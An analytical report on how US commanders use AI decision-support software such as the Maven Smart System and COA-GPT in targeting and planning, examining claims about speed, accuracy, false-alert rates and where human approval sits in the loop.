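# Why military commanders want AI to inform their decisions but not to make them

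## How a military decision is made and where AI enters it

On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the American war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper released a video about how his forces were using artificial intelligence (AI). Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. He said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, and that AI tools can finish in seconds work that once took hours and sometimes days. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) also reports that he did not name the tools and that his forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets.

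Cooper wants AI to help with the work that comes before a decision and people to make the decision. Other American commanders have said much the same. Task & Purpose (2026) describes them as repeatedly trying to reassure troops and the public, even though the extent of AI's part in a strike "remains fluid". Whether their position is coherent depends on where the preparatory work ends and the decision begins. That boundary is hard to determine because a headquarters reaches a decision in many steps, and software can take part in most of them.

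### From the first reports to the strike

Suppose missiles keep falling on an allied air base and a commander has orders to stop them. She works at the operational level, between single battles and national strategy, where officers plan and run campaigns. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders are especially interested in AI at this level because they have to combine a lot of information quickly. Much of this information changes while a commander is reading it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists what a senior commander has to track: the number, condition, position and supply of her own units, the same facts about the enemy, and the terrain, weather, delays and politics.

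The commander's staff first receives drone video, radar tracks, intercepted calls and units' reports on their stocks. They sort through these to work out where the missiles are coming from. Several kinds of AI can be used at once at this stage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes image models that pick out vehicles in live video, audio systems that translate and summarise intercepted speech, and language models that vendors advertise for drafting briefings.

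The staff then drafts courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander to choose from. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* restates the US Army's seven-step doctrine for this. The steps start with the mission, continue with developing, analysing and comparing courses of action, and end with a choice and a written order. In this case the staff might propose hunting the launchers from the air, destroying the depots that supply them, or moving more air defences to the base and waiting out the attacks.

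*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts decision support software by whether its output is descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A map of past launch sites is descriptive, a forecast of where the enemy will fire from tomorrow is predictive, and a ranked list of plans is prescriptive. One product may do all three, so a staff that bought software for better maps may find that it also recommends plans.

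The commander chooses the hunt. Under mission command, the doctrine that a commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates free to decide how to achieve it, her order need not go much further than that. Her air staff has to turn it into flights, and this takes longer than most outsiders would guess. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, lay out the standard American timetable for planned air strikes, which runs for 72 hours before the day of the attack:

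| Hours before the day of the attack | What the staff does | Where AI could help, in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's view |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turns the commander's guidance into objectives | Outside their study |
| 60 to 36 | Develops and ranks targets | One shared, current target list in place of spreadsheets and slides |
| 48 to 18 | Matches targets with weapons, then assigns aircraft and tankers | Little for choosing weapons; a great deal for scheduling |
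| 18 to 12 | Writes and sends the orders | Near-automatic drafting of documents with rigid formats |

Several commands often keep separate copies of the target list, and the copies stop matching. If new information moves a building onto the no-strike list and a planner is still working from yesterday's spreadsheet, aircraft may bomb it. Scheduling resembles the problem that parcel companies solve every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think algorithms could produce in minutes a draft schedule that now takes a staff 12 to 18 hours, with a few more hours for people to review and revise it. They leave choosing weapons and planning the tactical mission to experienced officers because they do not expect software to do this reliably. Their figures are estimates for a system that does not yet exist. The nearest working precedent is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that US commands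 use for targeting, but its record comes mainly from artillery and missile fire, which is simpler to organise.

A mobile launcher rarely stays in one place for 72 hours, so air staffs use a separate, faster process for targets that turn up late, but they hold back only a small number of aircraft for it. Maven passes target data and fire orders to artillery units automatically, but only after a person has approved the strike. After the strike, analysts judge the damage from imagery and mission reports, and their findings shape the next list of targets.

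The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. A commander could therefore hand a very large share of the work to software and still truthfully say that people decide what to shoot. This division of work also means that an error can enter long before anyone decides whether to fire. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of a "cascading effect" in which even logistics software ends up influencing how a force fights.

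Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force summarized the sequence in four words: observe, orient, decide, act. Reports come in during the observe step, and the staff builds its picture from them during the orient step. The choice and the strike follow, and their results are new observations. Officers use Boyd's cycle to talk about tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions. Cooper was describing tempo when he said that AI let his leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. If software shortens the first two steps, a force can complete the cycle sooner without anyone thinking faster at the moment of decision. A staff could also use some of the time saved to review plans and try out alternatives, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out in discussing ammunition supply.

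### The same software, with and without a person

During the hunt, a drone films a long vehicle under netting beside a road. An image classifier, software trained to sort pictures into categories, labels the vehicle a probable missile launcher.

In one arrangement, the label appears on a duty officer's screen with the coordinates and a note of which aircraft could get there. He looks at the video, asks for a second pass, checks the no-strike list, and approves the strike or drops it. The software he is using is a decision support system, which collects and interprets information and may recommend an action that a person then accepts, changes or rejects. In another arrangement, the label goes straight to an armed drone circling nearby, and the drone attacks. This is autonomy, a system's ability to choose and carry out an action without a person's approval. The classifier and its error rate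 are the same in both cases, but only the first arrangement requires a person to approve the strike.

Some weapons have had both automatic and manual modes for decades. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on. With the mode off, a person has to act before anything launches. A report that a force has autonomous technology is therefore not very informative unless it also specifies which mode is in use.

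Officers describe these arrangements by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, as the duty officer does with the launcher. A person on the loop watches and can stop the system. For example, the drone signals that it will attack in twenty seconds and does so unless the person intervenes. A person out of the loop might send the drone to search a valley but has no part in what it does there. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) quotes Cooper claiming the strictest arrangement at the Pentagon in April: "Humans are always in the loop in this process."

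The difference between "in" and "on" the loop is easy to miss. If the duty officer is on the loop and looking at another screen, the strike goes ahead, which it would not do if he were in the loop. This report therefore counts a supervised system as autonomous, as does the US directive on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Other writers use the terms more loosely. Nadibaidze and colleagues speak of people "in" or "on" the loop when they discuss decision support, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate the various terms for autonomous weapons.

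Even with the terms defined, some cases are hard to classify, and most of these depend on what exactly the person approved. Wood and colleagues describe a Ukrainian add-on for drones that completes an attack after jamming has cut the radio link. If the pilot had already picked out the target, a person approved that strike and the drone only completed it. They also describe long-range anti-ship missiles that can select a particular ship within a group after a person has approved an attack on the group. A commander who says that people make the final decision could mean either case, although the person decides less in the second.

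Having a person in the loop also does not determine how well that person decides. The duty officer is in the loop whether he studies the video for ten minutes or clicks through it in ten seconds. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, when in some cases the software seems to weaken the human role.

### Why "AI" is too broad a word

The hunt for the launcher has so far used several very different technologies that are all called AI. Wood and colleagues want to avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible, because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. That is probably too much to expect of ordinary speech, but the failures they have in mind do differ.

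An image classifier learns from example pictures and does badly on pictures unlike them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the standard example of a model that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. A model trained on sharp images may also fail when combat leaves it only blurred ones. Classifiers report a confidence score, but the score can be high when the classification is wrong, so the duty officer cannot rely on it to decide when to check again. Large training sets only partly solve the problem. The makers of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertise more than 800,000 training frames, which Wood and colleagues estimate would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can choose still frames with care, but it does show that the total number of images doesn't indicate how many show deserts.

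A route optimiser searches for a schedule that fits the targets, aircraft, tankers and rules that planners give it. Its plans go wrong when those inputs are inaccurate or leave out something that matters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so an optimiser that relies on them may plan to collect shells from an empty depot. Wood and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software that schedules maintenance. In a war of attrition, a commander may want only minimal repairs on aircraft she expects to lose soon, and a program trained on peacetime records could easily fail to account for that.

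Language models produce likely sequences of words, and the result is fluent whether or not it is true. CSET warns that they can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it. A summary can also introduce a subtler error by replacing a legal term with a near-synonym. For example, "hostile act" and "hostile intent" mean different things in rules about when troops may open fire, though a casual reader may think them interchangeable. Wood and colleagues go further and call every output of such a model a fabrication that often happens to be true. That seems too strong as a guide to how the models should be used, since they approve of a Pentagon tool that uses a language model mainly to find policy documents, which people can then read.

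Forecasts of what the enemy will do have a different kind of limit, which better software will not remove. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to tossing a coin. After enough tosses, an observer knows very precisely that the odds are even but still cannot predict the next toss. The launcher's movements tonight may also be unpredictable, because its crew may not have decided where to go.

Commercial products mix these technologies. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, combines image models, text analysis, user-defined alerts and a window for asking questions in plain English. An officer who approves a strike based on such a product is relying on all of them at once, and each needs a different check. He can ask for another picture of the vehicle under the netting. He needs to know how old the stock reports are to check the schedule, and he has to read the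 original report to check the summary.

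## What commanders want from AI: faster and more accurate information

When General Joseph Votel led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, his staff collected far more information than it could read. "We oftentimes were leaving a lot of information on the floor," he recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He blames a shortage of analysts. He favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

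In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a company that sells satellite imagery, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports the executive's estimate and adds that military drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's. In Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss a case in which five people did watch a screen all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson is a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* traces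 Maven to the same shortage of people who could read imagery.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from its start in 2017, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Sensors produced files in different formats, and some analysts carried printouts from one terminal to another.

These complaints are about timeliness and accuracy. Information is timely if it reaches someone who can still act on it, and accurate if it matches what is there. A correct report that a missile launcher was in an orchard at noon is of little use at six o'clock if the launcher has driven off. A report that arrives within seconds but mistakes a timber lorry for the launcher may be worse than no report. Neil Thurgood, a retired general who used to run the US Army's office for rapid technology projects, wants AI to help with both.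 He said at a symposium covered by Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, that it should help a commander make "better decisions and more timely decisions". So far, the public evidence that AI makes information more timely is much stronger than the evidence that it makes it more accurate.

### One radar report and six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a decision support system by six functions: it takes in data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that follow a decision, shares its information, and connects to other systems. Suppose a radar near the air base tracks an incoming missile and traces its path back to an orchard.

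The software takes in the radar report and links it to other information it has about the orchard, perhaps last week's satellite picture, an intercepted call and a social media post about a loud noise. It then gives each user different information. The air defence crew gets the missile's track and a list of units that could intercept it. The officer in charge of artillery gets the orchard as a probable target, with a priority and a suggested battery to fire at it. A supply planner gets a warning that this battery is short of rockets.

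With the Maven Smart System, an analyst who suspects a pattern can build a display of every launch near a particular road by hour of the day, without waiting for a programmer. If the commander approves a strike, the software fills in the fire order in the required format and sends it. An allied headquarters receives a version without the details that allies may not see. The software also connects directly to the Army's artillery control software, so nobody has to retype the coordinates and risk getting a digit wrong.

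Only the generating function produces a new claim about the enemy. The others store, arrange or move information that the headquarters already has, and they can save a lot of time even if the image recognition is mediocre. But they spread errors just as efficiently. If the radar's estimate is a kilometre out, the artillery officer, the supply planner and the allies all receive the same wrong location. When three headquarters agree because they share one database, a commander may mistake their agreement for confirmation from three independent sources.

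### From an old tank to every command

Project Maven began with drone video. Its first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. They later tried it again with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm flagged a person hiding in the bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen. However, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, describes a test on recorded video in which the software detected a man in less than a second, while a human viewer had needed 40 seconds.

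Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018. Cukor had wanted a digital map on which a soldier could click a dot to get a target's coordinates. He took the idea to Palantir, and it became the Maven Smart System.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, first tried AI for targeting in August 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test that summer at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the suggestion, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. OODA Loop calls this the first American strike on a target that an AI program had located and identified. Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, keeps a photograph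 of the burning tank and says that it showed "the art of the possible". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote the same phrase but add that the test "did not go especially well". Both accounts can be true, because the chain from image to rocket worked, but an old tank that nobody is trying to hide is about the easiest target an image classifier could have.

The corps then ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to fit them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes engineers who sat beside soldiers during the exercises and collected complaints. One soldier complained early on that the software did not work. On another occasion, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse because the weather had changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when their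 accuracy dropped. It is encouraging that they noticed, though accuracy must have varied a great deal for people to see the difference during an exercise.

Maven's first large wartime use came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to Bateman and Manson, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite imagery and pressed their suppliers to retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the armoured column heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a term it chose to avoid appearing to hand over targets. According to Kraus, it passed on 70 of these on some days and 267 on the busiest.

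After that the system spread quickly. By early 2024 its algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. NATO bought a version in spring 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of American operational headquarters, had licences. The Army's V Corps used it in a 2026 exercise as a "digital spotter", according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*. Estimates of the number of users are uncertain. A US admiral gave a figure of 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS's current estimate of roughly 80,000 relies on Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget.

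### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's value is a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had performed as well as the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Officials and analysts have repeated the comparison since, usually as "20 people doing the work of 2,000".

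Probasco does not define "performance", give error rates for either cell, or cite a source for the figure of 2,000. Performance could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time from detection to strike, or something else. The two staff counts are also worded differently. The corps had 20 people *in* its cell, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff members, who may have included people supporting it from elsewhere. If so, a fair count for Maven would also have to include the people who supported it. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on the system, and some of their engineers were in the room.

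The settings also differed. Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and build up to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was looking for a real enemy who was trying to hide among civilians. The date of the Scarlet Dragon result is also uncertain, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022 and CSIS in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

Probasco's paper, which made the comparison, came out of a formal agreement between CSET, a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and the corps. The corps supplied data from the system and let the researchers attend its training, which gave them access that nobody else had. But the paper is about how the Army managed to get such software built, and it leaves out the system's details because the system was in operational use. The comparison takes up only a few lines and was never meant to be relied on as heavily as it now is.

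Cukor's remark about analysts' time allows a rough check of the factor of 100. If 97 percent of the work of 2,000 people was gathering data and software did all of it, the remaining analysis would still take 60 people. Getting down to 20 would mean that the analysis also went three times faster, or that the corps had an easier job. Cukor probably didn't intend his offhand remark to be taken this literally, but it suggests that most of the saving came from bringing data together and much less from software that recognises tanks. Twenty years of better networks and satellites must also account for some of it. The corps very likely saved a lot of labour, but the factor of 100 was not measured.

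### Ammunition, air strikes and the problem of access

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would like to see gains of this size outside targeting and discuss two cases. The first is ammunition, which artillery will use up faster if Maven helps it fire sooner and more often.

To supply units, planners forecast demand, find out what each unit has left, write an order, and arrange trucks and routes. Maven already holds the list of upcoming targets, which would help with the forecast. The Army is developing digital stock reports to replace the unreliable ones that units now send. If Maven also had data on depot contents and the state of transport units, it could keep a draft order up to date, and a commander would only have to review and send it. To help arrange trucks and routes, Maven would need a live map of which roads are passable and safe.

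Their other case is the 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes, where they value AI for its speed and, nearly as much, for making it possible to change a plan late. The target list locks 36 hours before the day of the attack. During the Iraq invasion, General Tommy Franks wanted to move a couple of dozen known targets forward to the next day or the day after, but he had to wait three or four days. One of the two authors saw his frustration firsthand. Each new target takes an aircraft from another mission, which changes which aircraft need refueling and when, and the changes soon become too many for people to trace in time. Scheduling software like that used by parcel companies could offer planners a few workable ways to fit the new targets in.

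Getting the data for this is harder than building the software, which would take a lot of work but no new invention. Suppose attacking an enemy launcher requires four long-range missiles of a particular type. The database shows that one squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. It does not show whether the pilots are currently qualified to fire them, because the squadron keeps that record itself. Even with a live picture of the launcher, headquarters might not know whether its own pilots can attack it until someone phones the squadron. Information about truck drivers, spare parts and shells in transit is hard to get for the same reason. Much of this information is in local spreadsheets and slides, which units think of as office paperwork.

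Units are reluctant to share their records because they worry, understandably, that outsiders will misread the data or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the solution is to involve the data's owners in designing the system, and they welcome Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 order that the services open up their data. But a Pentagon review called for much the same thing twenty years ago. Since then the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but hardly any better at sharing stock and crew records. There are also physical limits. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages Army data and AI projects, says in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) that strategic headquarters have almost unlimited storage and computing power, but troops on the front line do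 not.

Secrecy also delays intelligence. A drone crew may need a report that it is not cleared to read, so someone has to remove whatever would reveal the source and issue the rest at a lower classification. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers in 2026 that his forces had used AI to do this quickly during the war with Iran, so that drone operators got the intelligence sooner. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports his testimony but gives no figure for the time saved.

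Rewriting intelligence documents for wider release may be the clearest case of AI improving timeliness alone, since a crew learns earlier what the intelligence services already know. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this among the safer uses of language models because the task is narrow. It still carries some risk. If the shortened version drops the word "possible" from "possible launcher", the crew will receive the report sooner but understand it less well than the analyst who wrote it.

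### How much faster, and how accurate

Officials claim very large gains in speed. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Manson that the United States could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once language models were added to Maven. GZERO Media (2026) also attributes the last two numbers to Manson, but as targets that the system can *process*. This difference matters because software can list 5,000 targets in a day without adding any bombs or tankers. On either reading, the figures describe capacity, and they come from an official of an agency that helped to run the programme. The record of 267 points of interest in a day in Ukraine is more useful because it counts something that happened, although it is several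 years and many software versions old. Counts of targets struck in Iran describe the output of a whole force and do not isolate the software's contribution.

Probasco reports that Army leaders have an even higher goal of making 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If the members of a 20-person cell split these evenly and worked alone, each would have 72 seconds per target.

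Maven finds and moves information faster than printouts and spreadsheets did, but it is harder to establish whether that information is accurate. Commanders care about accuracy at least as much as speed. Helen Toner of CSET points out in National Herald that they want to strike at scale but also to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets.

The published figures on accuracy are few and mostly old. In the early Somalia deployment, more than half of the detections were wrong. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that, in tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. The software was therefore faster but less accurate than the people it assists, at least on that task and at that date.

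Models have improved since then, probably by a lot. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has risen dramatically "by all accounts", and that it can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives no error rates to support either claim. No published figures cover the war with Iran or the language models that now summarise and sort reports inside Maven. Withholding some of these figures is reasonable, since an enemy who knew in what weather the classifiers fail would move in that weather. But it means that outsiders see the current system's speed advertised and have to take its accuracy on trust.

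Some gains in accuracy probably don't depend on better classifiers. A single shared no-strike list, for example, prevents mistakes caused by outdated copies. A person who no longer has to fetch data also has more time to check it, unless the headquarters cuts that time along with the work. Manson fears that this is already happening. According to GZERO Media's summary of her view, the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding".

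### Why most alerts can be wrong

The figures from Somalia and from the 2024 tests are also hard to compare, because "accuracy" can mean at least two things. It can be the share of real launchers that the software finds, or the share of its alerts that turn out to be launchers. Software can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in a region and 100 of them are missile launchers. The software finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the other vehicles. Most buyers would be delighted with such a product. It produces 95 correct alerts. Two percent of the remaining 9,900 vehicles is 198, so it also produces 198 false ones. Of the 293 alerts on the analysts' screens, 95 are right:

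95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32 percent

About two alerts in three point at something else, perhaps a timber lorry or a crane. Five launchers never appear on the screen at all. The cause is the rarity of launchers. There are 99 ordinary vehicles for every launcher, so even a small error rate among them yields more alerts than the launchers do. The same software gives very different results in places with more or fewer launchers:

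| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84 percent |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32 percent |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 200 | about 5 percent |

A vendor who tests the product on a range crowded with launchers could therefore truthfully report that most alerts are right, even though nearly all of them would be wrong when a commander used it to find a handful of launchers across a whole province. The Somalia figure also looks less damning for this reason. More than half of the detections were wrong, but a fairly good classifier would also produce that result if its targets were rare. Finding 99 percent of the launchers instead of 95 would hardly help, since only a third of the alerts would be right. Halving the rate of false flags from 2 percent to 1 would raise that share to almost half.

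The software is still useful. If an analyst spends one minute on each vehicle, looking at all 10,000 takes about 167 hours, while looking at only the 293 alerts takes less than five. This is the help that Votel was asking for, and it is very useful as long as someone checks each alert, because an alert in this example is a poor reason to fire at a vehicle.

A second look can eliminate most false alarms. If another sensor with the same error rates examined the 293 flagged vehicles and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm about 90 launchers and only 4 other vehicles. That independence is hard to achieve in practice. A crane under a net can look like a launcher to the drone, the satellite and a tired analyst, and a second classifier trained on the same pictures will tend to make the same mistakes.

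## Why commanders want AI to draft plans but not choose them

A commander with a perfectly accurate picture of the enemy still has to choose what to do. She can hunt the missile launchers, bomb their depots, or strengthen the base's air defences and wait. Each option takes aircraft or batteries away from other tasks, so her choice also sets priorities, and her order commits people to the chosen action and those priorities.

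General James Rainey wanted AI to help with everything up to the choice of a plan. He took over the US Army's Futures Command, its modernisation headquarters, in October 2022 and retired in autumn 2025, as DefenseScoop's *One thing Gen. Rainey says he left unaccomplished as he retires* (2025) reported. Between those dates, he said that he was "all in" on AI that helps to inform commanders, but that letting it make decisions "would be a disastrous mistake". Defense Daily's *AFC Chief 'All In' On AI*, which reports the remark, also reports that he compared AI with the nuclear arms race and the space race.

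Rainey gave part of his reasoning at a summit hosted by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. He said AI should let commanders make more, better and faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Futures Command’s Gen. Rainey reflects on AI’s potential in modern warfare*. He thought commanders were missing a "staggering" amount that they could know about the people and terrain around them. He argued that AI could start to supply this background information at once, because it doesn't need to be as certain as the intelligence an aircrew needs before it bombs a room.

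That standard depends on how much harm an error would do, which makes it hard to apply to plans. A commander can throw away a draft plan, but approving it sends crews to places where they may die, even if the text is unchanged. Potomac Officers Club's *Army Futures Commander Calls for Balance Between Humans, AI in Military Formations* reports that Rainey also warned commanders against relying *fully* on AI to make decisions, which leaves open how much they may rely on it in part.

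In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, commander of the Eighth Army, the US Army's force in South Korea, told reporters that he and "chat" had become "really close lately". Critics accused him of using ChatGPT to make military decisions. In U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he describes a much milder use, asking a chatbot about leadership and about how people make personal decisions that also affect their units. DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that his army did use AI in its routine work, including supply forecasts.

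His headquarters replied that it wanted systems that "enhance — not replace — human decision-making". A spokesman said in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI* that Taylor used no AI tool for personnel, operational or command decisions. This answers the accusation, but if a general uses a chatbot to work out how to make decisions, it could affect many of them even if he makes every one himself. Taylor also told the reporters that he wanted to decide "not faster, but at the right time", which differs from Rainey's aim. If the launcher crews are about to run out of missiles, the best plan may be to wait a day.

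### How software writes a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the complete instructions for a program that drafts courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich, who work at the Army Research Laboratory, built the program on GPT-4 Turbo. That language model is now several generations old, but the method would be the same with a newer one.

The commander gives the model an objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and coordinates. In the researchers' test, the objective was to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize a point on the far side. The researchers added short passages of doctrine on the standard forms of attack and defence. They also told the model to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The model then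 writes a plan with a name, a short explanation and a command for each unit, and another program draws the commands on a map as arrows. If the commander wants her helicopters to attack the enemy's, she types that and the model writes a new version. A draft takes seconds, and a finished plan takes a few minutes.

The program simulates the battle only after the commander approves the plan, so no earlier step calculates whether the plan will work. The instructions require the model to explain why its plan is feasible, why the expected losses are acceptable, how it suits the mission and how it differs from the alternatives. These are sensible tests, but the model that wrote the plan also writes the argument for it, so the commander and her staff have to check the plan itself.

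Commanders can start by checking whether the AI's draft plan is feasible. Suppose it sends four aircraft with infrared-guided missiles into a valley on a cloudy night. These missiles home in on heat, which thick cloud can hide. An officer who knows the weapon will see the problem at once, but others may approve the plan.

Hidden assumptions are harder to find. The draft may assume that the launchers reload only at two known depots, when the only evidence is one unconfirmed report. If there is a third depot, bombing the other two will not stop the missiles. A staff can look for such assumptions by asking what must be true for the plan to succeed, and what evidence supports it.

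The plan also has to fit the purpose of the mission. The commander's orders are to stop missiles landing on the base, and a plan that destroys the most launchers may do this badly if it uses the fighters that protect the runway. Software that ranks plans needs a score, and somebody has to decide what counts towards it. Goecks and Waytowich gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and took away 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Under that rule, losing a tank unit to destroy an enemy one doesn't change the score, but the loss matters to a commander who needs her tanks again the next day.

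Finally, the enemy will respond. Bombing the depots might lead the launcher crews to fire everything they have left before they lose it. In the *COA-GPT* test, the enemy's ground units moved to fixed positions and its one air unit flew a fixed patrol, so the plans were never tested against an enemy that adapted. Goecks and Waytowich leave a more realistic enemy to future work.

Software could take over some of this checking, such as looking up fuel, range and weather, and might do it better than a tired staff. Judging a plan against the mission's purpose is different, because two feasible plans can put different people at risk. Hunting the launchers endangers aircrews, bombing the depots may endanger civilians nearby, and waiting endangers everyone on the base. More accurate software would describe these risks better, but a commander would still have to decide which to accept.

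If a commander states her priorities in advance and lets the software pick the plan that fits them best, she is making the choice when she decides how much weight each priority gets, before seeing what those weights lead to. People often find out what they are unwilling to accept only when they see a plan that requires it.

### A plan against a player

Goecks and Waytowich compared the program with a human expert in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game they adapted to represent tanks, infantry and aircraft. They generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. The expert played the same battle 15 times.

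The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below the expert's, but people had written a good part of its plans by correcting them with standard instructions. One instruction was to send only the scouts to one bridge and to split most of the remaining force into two groups that would attack the enemy's artillery.

The program's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because each unit carried out its opening command for the whole battle, while the expert could give new commands throughout with a mouse and keyboard. Because the expert wasn't limited to an opening plan, the 3.4 percent looks rather good for the program, and the test provides little evidence about whether people would have written better plans.

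### The Air Force's trials against human staffs

The US Air Force has run larger trials with its own officers. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools with air battle managers and testing the tools on simulated problems.

In the first DASH, in spring 2025, crews decided which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object, such as a target to strike or a unit to resupply. They worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions with about the same rate of error. The unaided round came first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

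In the second trial that summer, the task was to match weapons with targets. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, General Claude gave the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to improve.

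Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account of the same trial, is more favorable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the human plans were often faulty too.

The factor of 400 leaves out the time it takes to check the plans. People took about 320 seconds per plan and the software 0.8. If an officer then spends one minute checking each machine-made plan, the advantage falls from 400 to about 5:

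320 / (0.8 + 60) ≈ 5.3

If each plan takes five minutes to check, the time saved almost disappears. This slightly understates the software's advantage, because human plans need checking too and an officer can stop at the first acceptable plan. But it suggests that the time saved depends mostly on how long checking takes, and that making the software ten times faster would hardly change it.

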